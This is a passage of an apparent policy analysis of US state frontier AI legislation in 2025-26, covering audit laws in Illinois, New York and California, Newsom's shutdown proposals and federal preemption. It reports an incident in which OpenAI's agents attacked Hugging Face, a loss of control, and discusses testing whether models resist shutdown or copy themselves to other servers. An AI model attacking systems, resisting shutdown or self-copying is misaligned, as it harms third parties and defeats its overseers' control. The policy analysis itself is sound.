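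The company said its reason was "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws that together lead towards a national framework. On the day of the House vote, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq (2026) describes as expressly designed to align with the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. A company that has already organised its compliance around two nearly identical laws loses little when a third state adopts the same definitions, and it benefits if the third law makes a fourth state less likely to write different ones.

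On this account, SB 53 and the RAISE Act made the Illinois law easier to pass because they had already reduced the extra cost of its disclosure rules almost to nothing. That left the audit as the main new burden, and it was modest and more than a year away. OpenAI may also have expected Congress to pass a national law eventually and preferred that it start from a text the company could accept.

In Illinois, SB 3444 also reflected OpenAI's earlier preferences. It would have treated a developer as compliant with its safety requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by European Union requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency, essentially the two routes that Chris Lehane had proposed to Newsom in August 2025. The bill would also have protected compliant developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. It failed, and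 OpenAI endorsed the audit bill, SB 315, instead. Anthropic had endorsed SB 315 as well, so in May a legislator could choose audits over a liability shield without opposition from the two best-known developers.

### Where the audit clause came from

An audit requirement like the one in Illinois had already appeared in New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, and in SB 53 before its last amendments.

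An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, required a large developer to hire an outside party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". New York discarded that clause, but Illinois's SB 315 uses the same words and was evidently drafted from it. Under both texts, the duty starts on the general starting date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Both require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has made senior staff responsible for compliance, and the lead auditor's signature. Both also require the developer to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years.

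This is the kind of survival that Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts, except that the next window opened in another state.

Illinois strengthened the audit clause by adding requirements on the auditor's expertise and independence, but it softened the auditor's report. New York's auditor would have listed "any identified instances of noncompliance", while the Illinois auditor says whether the developer "substantially complied" and describes material deviations.

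A larger difference is in the section that the auditor must check. In New York's early text, that section banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor would have had to consider whether a model was safe enough to release. In Illinois, advocates recovered the audit requirement in nearly identical wording but not the ban it was meant to enforce, so the audit there is much weaker.

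Sources disagree about when New York dropped its audit requirement, and the timing affects how much California's law is to blame. The NYU center says the legislature passed the requirement and then lost it in months of negotiation, and Steptoe's summary of the bill as passed also mentions audits. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), which goes through the sponsor's original proposals one at a time, attributes the loss to an amendment made before the governor's changes. MultiState's account is the most specific of the three and probably correct.

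If so, New York dropped its audit requirement by June 2025, when its legislature passed the bill, and California dropped its own around the beginning of September. No state had a frontier AI law at either time, so legislative fatigue can't have caused those two defeats.

The same amendment process removed the New York bill's whistleblower protections, and there the already-regulated argument did play a part. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said his office believed that most, if not all, of the conduct covered was "already covered in the New York Labor Law". So the bill's own sponsor made the argument, and the law he cited is not about AI. He may have been right, or he may have wanted a graceful way to give up a provision he could no longer defend.

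### What New York gave up to match California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, so she could compare it with California's law. MultiState says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if its entire text wasn't replaced with California's. She and Bores settled on a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, in 2026.

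The next table compares the versions. It follows MultiState's account, with the final duties as Mondaq (2026) describes them.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Final RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the developer finds an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
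| Small models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Regulator | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No dedicated regulator |

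The ban on releasing dangerous models was the greatest loss. It would have been a further mandate restricting what companies could do, whereas the final act only requires developers to assess and disclose the risk.

The final act also defines an incident much more narrowly than the early Senate text did. The early text covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act, like SB 53, counts theft of weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. An event like the attack on Hugging Face would have fitted the early wording far better.

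This is the best evidence from any state that a first law can limit a later one. The final act adopts whole passages of California's text, including its list of what a framework must contain, and Hochul reportedly threatened a veto, with California's law as the alternative. If she had only wanted a weaker bill, she could have cut the penalties and removed the ban without borrowing from California. Matching California also made the act stricter in one respect, because it halved the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe.

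But New York went beyond that limit. It kept its 72-hour deadline, set higher penalties for repeat violations, and created an office funded by developer fees. The office can make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", without a new vote by the legislature. SB 53 creates no comparable office. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors presented these additions as an improvement on California's law.

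Unlike the pivotal lawmaker in the bargaining model, a New York governor can answer a bill with her own text and threaten a veto if the sponsors reject it. She can therefore pull a bill towards the version she prefers whether or not another state has legislated. California's SB 53 gave Hochul a finished draft and a respectable reason for preferring it, but without that law she might still have written a weaker draft of her own.

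New York's experience also differs from fatigue as its proponents usually describe it. Hochul signed a law even though another state had already acted. California's act did limit how strict New York's law could be, because uniform rules were appealing.

### The second attempt in New York

The real test of fatigue in New York came after the amendment. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced S 10373 on 15 May, seven weeks after Hochul signed the final version. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would have restored outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks.

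It went beyond the Illinois act in some ways. The verifier would also have judged whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would have published the summary. From 2029, developers could have used only verifiers accredited by the office the RAISE Act created. A second bill, S 10456, directed that office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

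Both bills built on the first law, as the stepping-stone claim predicts. They used its definitions and gave its new office more to do. Gounardes, a sponsor of the first law, wrote at least one of them, so the claim that lawmakers move on after a signing doesn't hold for him.

Both bills failed, however, as the fatigue claim predicts. S 10373 went to the Senate's technology committee on the day he introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no later action. A bill can die in committee without anyone voting against it or giving a reason, so the record doesn't show whether senators thought the RAISE Act was enough, disliked audits, or never considered the question.

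Lack of time does not explain the outcome in New York. The legislature held its last votes on AI bills in early June, which left three weeks, but Illinois passed SB 315 in less time. The difference was that legislative leaders in Illinois wanted the bill. New York's leaders also found time that session for other AI bills. Steptoe lists at least six that passed both chambers, including rules on chatbots for minors, a ban on chatbot toys, and a requirement for large employers to report how AI affects hiring.

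The same legislature had dropped audits a year earlier, when it had no frontier law, so the failure should not be attributed to the RAISE Act alone. Legislators may simply have still disliked audits. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the same proposal in the other chamber. It was introduced on 29 July, too late for the regular session, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027, but it suggests that they intend to return to the subject.

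### Massachusetts, and the bills that stopped at disclosure

Massachusetts, which had no frontier AI law, came close to passing the strictest one in 2026. S 2630 copied California's text. The version that advanced, as part of a large economic development bill, kept California's 15-day reporting deadline but added an annual outside audit of each large developer. Developers would also have to publish a report on catastrophic risk, update it every 180 days, and have a third party evaluate their models within 30 days of each report.

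The Illinois act has no equivalent of the second check, which would test the models themselves roughly twice a year. The House voted two days after Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act. Because the frontier rules were part of a much larger bill, the votes are weak evidence of how many members supported those rules.

Virginia and Connecticut adopted milder measures after stricter bills had failed. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, and in 2026 the state ordered a study of whether independent organisations could assess AI systems. Connecticut failed twice to pass a broad AI law before it enacted SB 5. Because the stricter bills failed first, the milder measures can't have caused their failure.

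### Where attention went

In January, MultiState expected advocates to push for audit requirements in the existing laws. By May, it thought the AI safety community "seemed poised to take a year off" from large political battles and concentrate on implementing California's law. This is the clearest description in the 2026 record of the third fatigue mechanism, in which a first law diverts the few people who work on a subject. A small group can't provide the skilled staff that implementation needs and also lobby in ten capitals. SB 315 passed a few weeks after its text appeared, which shows that such a pause can end quickly when an opportunity arises.

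Few of the AI bills in the 2026 state sessions dealt with frontier models. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. The table above contains about 20 bills on frontier developers from states outside California. This count treats each bill number separately and includes New York's new Assembly bill but not Virginia's study. These bills make up a little over 1% of Engine's total, though a complete count might be somewhat higher. Engine found close to 100 bills on chatbots, or about 7%.

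Bills on AI in employment are harder to count nationally. Steptoe's five-state tracker allows a rough comparison, with about 20 entries mainly on chatbots, more than 20 on employment and 10 on frontier developers. Steptoe's editors chose the bills, and the five states include the most active on frontier AI, so frontier bills certainly make up a larger share of the tracker than of AI bills nationwide.

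If frontier bills made up a smaller share of AI bills after the first laws, that would not prove that legislators proposed fewer of them, because the total has been growing fast. MultiState put the number of AI bills in 2025 at well over 1,000. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bills in 2025 were on frontier developers, and 20 of 1,500 in 2026. The share would fall from 2% to 1.3%, although the number of frontier bills had not changed. If there had been only 10 in 2025, the share would have risen. MultiState says only that there are a handful of such bills each session, which is too vague to decide between these cases, and its totals may not use the same definition as Engine's.

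Enacted legislation shifted towards chatbots in 2026. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, five states passed chatbot laws in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. Engine counted at least a dozen new ones in 2026. Two states enacted their first frontier law in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois had added a comprehensive one.

The first frontier laws probably had little to do with that shift. Engine found chatbot bills in 34 states, and at most two of those had a frontier law that could have left legislators satisfied. Concern about children and vulnerable users is a more likely cause, because legislators can picture harm to them more easily than a catastrophe that has not happened. The shift resembles Downs's account of attention moving to a newer problem whether or not anyone has solved the old one.

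Chatbot rules sometimes accompanied frontier rules instead of competing with them. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and one in Illinois, required developers to publish plans for protecting children along with their other safety disclosures. Sponsors presumably hoped that the popularity of child protection would help pass the less popular frontier rules. Attention to chatbots also sometimes produced very strict law. Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, according to Engine, and allowed courts to order offending models shut down or retrained, which goes further than any state's frontier law.

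### Other explanations for the record

The 2026 votes are weak evidence that a first frontier law makes further legislation less likely. Both chambers voted for audits in Illinois and Massachusetts, which had no frontier law, while an audit bill died in committee in New York, which had one. But this compares one state with two that were chosen because their bills advanced, and it leaves out other states that had no first law and passed nothing. California doesn't fit the pattern, since it had a first law and passed audit laws later in 2026.

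Illinois is weak evidence against the fatigue claim because it had no frontier law before SB 315. In the bargaining model, its lawmakers compared the bill with having no rules, and they should be most willing to accept a strict bill when that is the alternative. They could also copy tested definitions from states whose laws the largest companies were already following. A first law may therefore help other states more than the state that passes it, because other states can use the draft and the precedent but have no tolerable law of their own to fall back on.

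That advantage won't last, because Illinois now has its own law and any later bill to set safety standards will have to compete with it. Legislators will have an occasion to return to the subject each year from 2029, when the act requires the state's emergency management agency to start sending them annual reports that can recommend changes. The act also preempts local AI regulation, so cities can't go further in the meantime.

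Party control fits the results at least as well as the first frontier AI laws do. Democrats hold both chambers in California, New York, Illinois, Connecticut and Massachusetts. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had to pass Republican-controlled legislatures while the Trump administration was pressing states not to regulate AI. The Illinois vote shows that Republican legislators will support a frontier law in some circumstances, but Democrats there did not need their votes.

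Federal pressure could also have held states back. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Engine reports that the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before that act had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a milder one based on notice and disclosure. Legislators elsewhere might reasonably have concluded that copying California was safer than trying something stricter. California's law would then appear to have discouraged stricter bills when the actual cause was the threat of a federal lawsuit. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, so the threat may have influenced her too, although she had her own reasons to want uniform rules.

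The administration's threats can't explain everything, because Illinois and Massachusetts faced the same ones and went ahead with audits. The threats may even have encouraged states to use a common text, because the administration's main complaint was about a patchwork of different rules, and three nearly identical laws don't fit that description well.

Lobbying and campaign money are harder to assess. The New York sponsors said they had faced "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists", and the NYU center attributes the loss of audits there to industry influence. In Illinois the trade groups fought the bill without OpenAI and Anthropic. A divided industry has less influence than a united one, which could explain much of the difference between the two states without reference to earlier laws. Campaign money can also influence lawmakers without leaving a record, because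 a lawmaker who fears that a wealthy donor will fund her opponent can let an audit bill die in committee or say that the state already has a law.

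## What California did after its first frontier AI law

California is the closest test of the fatigue claim, because the governor and legislature that approved SB 53 faced the same subject again within a year. They did little about frontier models in the first half of 2026 and a great deal in the second half. Between the two periods, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, so the later activity doesn't by itself show that SB 53 made further action easier.

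### The months before the attack

SB 53 took effect in January. That month the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's budget adviser, sent the Attorney General its review of a proposed ballot initiative that went much further. The initiative would have created a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body that could regulate frontier AI companies. Its backers clearly did not think SB 53 had settled the matter, but people who draft ballot initiatives are less likely than most to be reassured by a weak law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), published on 17 November, does not include such a commission in its list of state laws.

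Newsom's own work on AI that spring dealt with other subjects. On 30 March he ordered tougher standards for companies that sell AI to the state, according to the California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). In May he signed an order on AI and jobs. Its preamble (California Governor's Office, 2026) mentions frontier models in a list of his administration's earlier work, including the 2025 expert report.

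Newsom signed a frontier law and then turned to something else, as the fatigue claim predicts. But he had already rejected stricter rules in 2024, when California had no frontier law. SB 53 had also only just taken effect, so even someone who wanted to strengthen it might have waited to see how it worked.

Proposals to require companies to be able to shut down their models were also rare in these months, in California and elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, compared six state frontier bills with European rules and voluntary commitments and found that this "kill switch" requirement had lost support. SB 1047's version, one of the bill's most controversial provisions, had extended to copies and modified versions of a model. None of the newer bills in the study, from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan,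 included the requirement.

SB 53 is unlikely to be the reason. Michigan had no frontier law to satisfy its legislators, and Illinois had none when its bill was written, yet both states' bills also left out shutdown. The defeat of SB 1047 and the opposition of AI companies are better explanations, because sponsors in every state knew about them. Still, fatigue would be hard to detect at this stage, since legislators who decide not to write a bill don't have to give a reason.

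Two bills on AI auditors did advance. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1405. Both had been before the legislature since early 2025, so neither SB 53 nor the events of July could have inspired them.

### The attack on Hugging Face and its political effects

Legislators had mostly heard about loss of control as a prediction until it happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

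Newsom did not issue his order on frontier AI until 18 September, two months later. Before then, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He thought that within a year a similar incident could end with AI taking over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported his call.

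Two California members of Congress responded that weekend. Ro Khanna wanted liability or criminal penalties for AI companies and a ban on AI that improves itself. Ted Lieu wanted the House called back to Washington to legislate. Speaker Mike Johnson refused, saying that nobody needed to panic and that the country could lose a race with China.

The timing suggests that the attack was not the only cause of Newsom's order. The executives' statements probably mattered too, because they made it much harder to argue that new rules would be hostile to the industry. In a statement quoted by TheWrap, Newsom himself cited them, saying oversight was needed "especially when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation". Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, though Musk had supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

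### Two laws about auditors

On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq describes them as the country's first regulatory framework for AI auditors.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential. An auditing body that can show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an independent verification organisation, or IVO. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, its methods and any funding that could affect its independence. The first report is due at least a year after designation.

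The law gives developers a modest incentive to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that it was audited under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

How much an audit's legal benefit is worth to a developer depends on how likely it thinks a lawsuit is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 5% chance of paying $200 million in damages and expects an audit to reduce any such payment by a tenth. The audit is then worth $1 million to the developer, so it will pay $500,000 for one but not $3 million. A developer that expects a bad result has even less reason to buy an audit, because the findings could help whoever sues it. Voluntary audits will therefore tend to attract developers that expect good results, which need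 them least.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the same agency before they sell or carry out an audit of a company's compliance with California's AI laws. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. In each report, auditors must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and what they could not establish. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

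Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so neither adds to the duties that SB 53 placed on frontier developers. In Illinois, by contrast, large developers will need an annual audit from 2028.

They may still make such a duty easier to impose. Once California has a registry and a credential, opponents will find it harder to object that there are no certified auditors, as trade groups did in Illinois. SB 813 also addresses the complaint about duplication. It directs the agency to minimize duplicate work, for example by checking audits that a company has already had under substantially similar rules for gaps and then accepting them.

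The opposite risk is that a company argues that a voluntary scheme with state-approved auditors is enough, especially if every large developer joins it. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that full participation in even a modest programme reassures people. Newsom, at least, still asked for compulsory verification nine days after signing the two laws.

### Executive Order N-9-26

The order of 18 September sped up the work on both laws, moving some deadlines forward by about a year. The Government Operations Agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs. (Mondaq gives both that date and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the auditor registry.)

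The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on four proposals, according to TheWrap. The first would have IVOs work inside the companies' labs and audit them regularly. The second would have IVOs verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce under state law. The third would give frontier models a kill switch, which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis. The fourth would widen the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack.

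Some of these ideas came from SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom had vetoed the kill switch and the outside audits, and was now asking his agencies how to require them. The order did not impose either, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order only asked experts to consider a kill switch.

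On 27 October the Assembly held an oversight hearing on how SB 53 was working. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that members questioned executives and experts about companies losing control of their agents. Bauer-Kahan said it wasn't acceptable to release these models "and then accept the consequences", and promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

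At a hearing on the results of SB 53, a natural place for members to say that the law had closed the subject, the committee chair concluded that it had not. Her own auditor bill had also just become law, the sort of achievement that is supposed to make a legislator move on.

### The November recommendations

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report covers only catastrophic risk.

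The table compares its main recommendations with the vetoed bill and the law that replaced it.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None; each company writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside check | Companies hire auditors | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and deployment |
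| Shutdown | Companies must be able to shut models down | No requirement | Companies must show that they can, and the state may order it in an emergency |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | Companies disclose the computing power they use for it; the state may limit it |

The report returns to the aims of SB 1047 on the first three subjects and goes further on shutdown. Random Lengths News, a local paper that printed the governor's announcement, says the principle behind the standards is that "the state, not companies themselves" decides what every company must do. SB 53, in principle, leaves that decision to the companies.

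The verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if one lacked independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report also suggests that officials might choose each company's verifier. Illinois lets developers choose their own, but having officials choose would ease the pressure on verifiers to stay on good terms with the companies.

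Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

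Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the United Arab Emirates newspaper, says companies would have to prepare shutdown and containment plans with the cloud providers that run their models. The plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Outside specialists would test them regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist being shut down or copy itself to other servers. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not. The article also says that models already running on servers outside the developer's control are hard to disable.

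The experts wanted to shorten the deadline for reporting a critical incident to 48 hours, or 24 when a catastrophe was imminent. They also wanted to extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

The most novel recommendation would let the state cap research in which AI systems design their successors, if that research created a material risk of catastrophe. But the report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The AI Special Session campaign quotes this line on its website and argues in *Newsom* that the cap should begin now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, overstated the recommendation when he said the report included a ban on such research, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

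Several groups that had worked on the earlier laws asked for further legislation. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, called on Newsom and the legislature to enact the recommendations immediately. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, did the same. Policy feedback theory predicts that an auditing industry will lobby for audits. AVERI's support is a small, early example, though nothing suggests that California's laws led to the group's creation.

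Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. The statement came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now the company's chief global affairs officer, who helped lead Newsom's first expert group in 2025. As his career shows, people who write the background papers for a first law may later help decide how companies respond to the second.

### Why shutdown came back

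From January to June, California Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature focused on auditors, procurement and jobs, and the CSIS study found little support for shutdown requirements anywhere. From July to November, Newsom asked for a kill switch, his agencies recommended one that the state would have the power to use, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. SB 53 was in force the whole time, so it can't explain the difference between the two periods.

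In the bargaining model of how one law affects the next, this looks like a change in what the pivotal lawmaker wants. Suppose again that SB 53's strictness is 3 and that Newsom's ideal was 4, so he would accept nothing stricter than 5. If the events of the summer moved his ideal to 7, the strictest bill he would accept rises to 11. A bill at 10, which he would have vetoed in the spring, now passes despite the existing law. That change is much larger than the bargaining loss SB 53 might have caused.

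Newsom had other reasons to change his mind. CalMatters described him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and in each of his announcements he contrasts California with President Trump, who has resisted AI rules. He also leaves office in January, so his successor will face most of the practical difficulties. He would have had these motives without an attack, but acting on them would have helped him much less if voters had not been alarmed.

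When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he listed the work his administration already had under way as part of his case for not signing. In September 2026 he said California was "building on the strongest AI regulatory framework in the nation" while asking for stricter rules. Politicians can use existing measures to argue for or against new ones, and their choice depends mostly on what they already want to do.

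### What SB 53 contributed

SB 53's supporters had hoped that its reports would inform later rules, but there is little sign that they did so here. The public learned of the attack because the companies disclosed it. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report it, and the state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The law also exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature, so outsiders could not request them sooner.

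The Office of Emergency Services is a possible exception. It receives the confidential reports, and the Government Operations Agency consulted it on the recommendations. The reports may have shaped its advice, but nobody outside the government can check this.

The law's text was more useful. Two of the four proposals in Newsom's order would amend it directly, by having outsiders verify the documents it requires and by widening its definition of an incident. Because SB 53 already had a definition, the attack exposed a specific fault legislators could correct. Explaining a gap in an existing law to a busy legislator is easier than persuading her that a new subject needs a law. In this case the first law's weakness helped the argument for a stronger one, as Jacobs and Weaver's theory of self-undermining policies would predict.

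The existing laws may also have saved time. Newsom's first expert group took about nine months after the 2024 veto to produce its final report, which was 53 pages long according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The second group produced an 85-page report in two months. It could start from the first report, SB 53 and SB 813, but it also had a deadline that Newsom had set during a public scare, and that deadline could account for most of the difference.

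Without SB 53, Newsom could still have issued much of his order. SB 1047, which his staff knew well, included both audits and shutdown, and SB 813 would have supplied the verifiers. But he would have had no reporting system to widen and no published frameworks to verify, and the legislature would have had to create both. This suggests that the incidents and the executives' warnings prompted the response, and that SB 53 made it somewhat quicker and more precise.

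Congress faced the same incidents without a frontier law of its own, and its leaders declined to act. This contrast with California is weak evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because Republicans led the House while Democrats ran California, and that difference is enough to explain the result.

California's experience is therefore better evidence against a strong version of the fatigue claim than for the stepping-stone claim. It shows that a disclosure law doesn't prevent a governor from demanding much stricter rules a year later if something frightening happens. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary years. The quiet period between January and July was short, and nobody knows whether California would have returned to audits in 2027 if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

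### Bills waiting for the new legislature

By early December, none of the recommendations had become law. California had imposed no new mandates on frontier developers in the 14 months since Newsom signed SB 53.

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He could have called a special session, but he wanted legislative leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). On 1 December he announced another executive order for the following week, which would let agencies begin preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

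Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills by then. They could not file them until the new legislature met on 7 December. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, which would bring the voluntary scheme in his own SB 813 closer to a requirement. Josh Becker, another Democratic senator, has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require large developers to devote a set share of their research to safety, publish the amount and have an outsider verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

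Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will not vote on these bills because he has won a seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. The third fatigue mechanism, in which a first law's sponsors lose interest, has so far not affected the main people involved in California. But Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in the state, and they would have to follow several complicated bills at once.

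The decision now belongs mainly to Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, who takes office in January. He called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. His list did not include limits on AI that designs AI, the recommendation that could slow companies down the most. His spokesman did not immediately say whether Becerra would call a special session.

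Moses notes that California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so a bill that Becerra signed in 2027 would begin to apply in 2028. The legislature can make a law take effect sooner by declaring it urgent, but this requires a two-thirds vote. A minority of legislators could therefore delay the new rules even if most members and the governor wanted them immediately.

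## Federal proposals to replace or cap the state laws

A state legislator who is told that an audit bill duplicates existing law can check the claim and still vote for the bill, but Congress could take that choice away. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. If Congress copied the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and barred states from adding to them, a later state audit law would be void even if every legislator in the state thought the existing rules were too weak.

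How much authority states would lose depends on the kind of preemption. A federal floor overrides weaker state rules but lets states set stricter ones, while a federal ceiling overrides both. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, either kind would override California's 15-day deadline. Newsom's experts want to cut the state's deadline to 48 hours, which California could do only under a floor.

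### Pressure on states without a statute

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI rules before any state had a frontier law. A 2025 budget bill included a 10-year moratorium, which the Senate removed by 99 to 1 that July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An attempt to attach this language to the annual defence bill also failed.

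President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order can't repeal a statute, but the prospect of losing grants and facing a long lawsuit can discourage a legislature from passing one.

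The administration also lobbied against individual bills. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. On 12 February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Utah had no frontier law, so fatigue can't explain the failure. The letter shows that the administration's objections extended to disclosure rules with no audit requirement.

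On 20 March the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The commission would in effect tell states that existing federal regulation has displaced some of their AI rules. EPIC argued that the commission has no power to do this.

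### Mythos and the June draft

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, shifted both parties' positions somewhat. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and according to LawAI, she wrote that the announcement had motivated her.

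The White House took a smaller step around the beginning of June, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His administration had reportedly considered compulsory testing. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported the same week that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. Companies can also use a voluntary federal scheme to argue against state rules, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to Newsom by citing its own testing agreement with a federal body.

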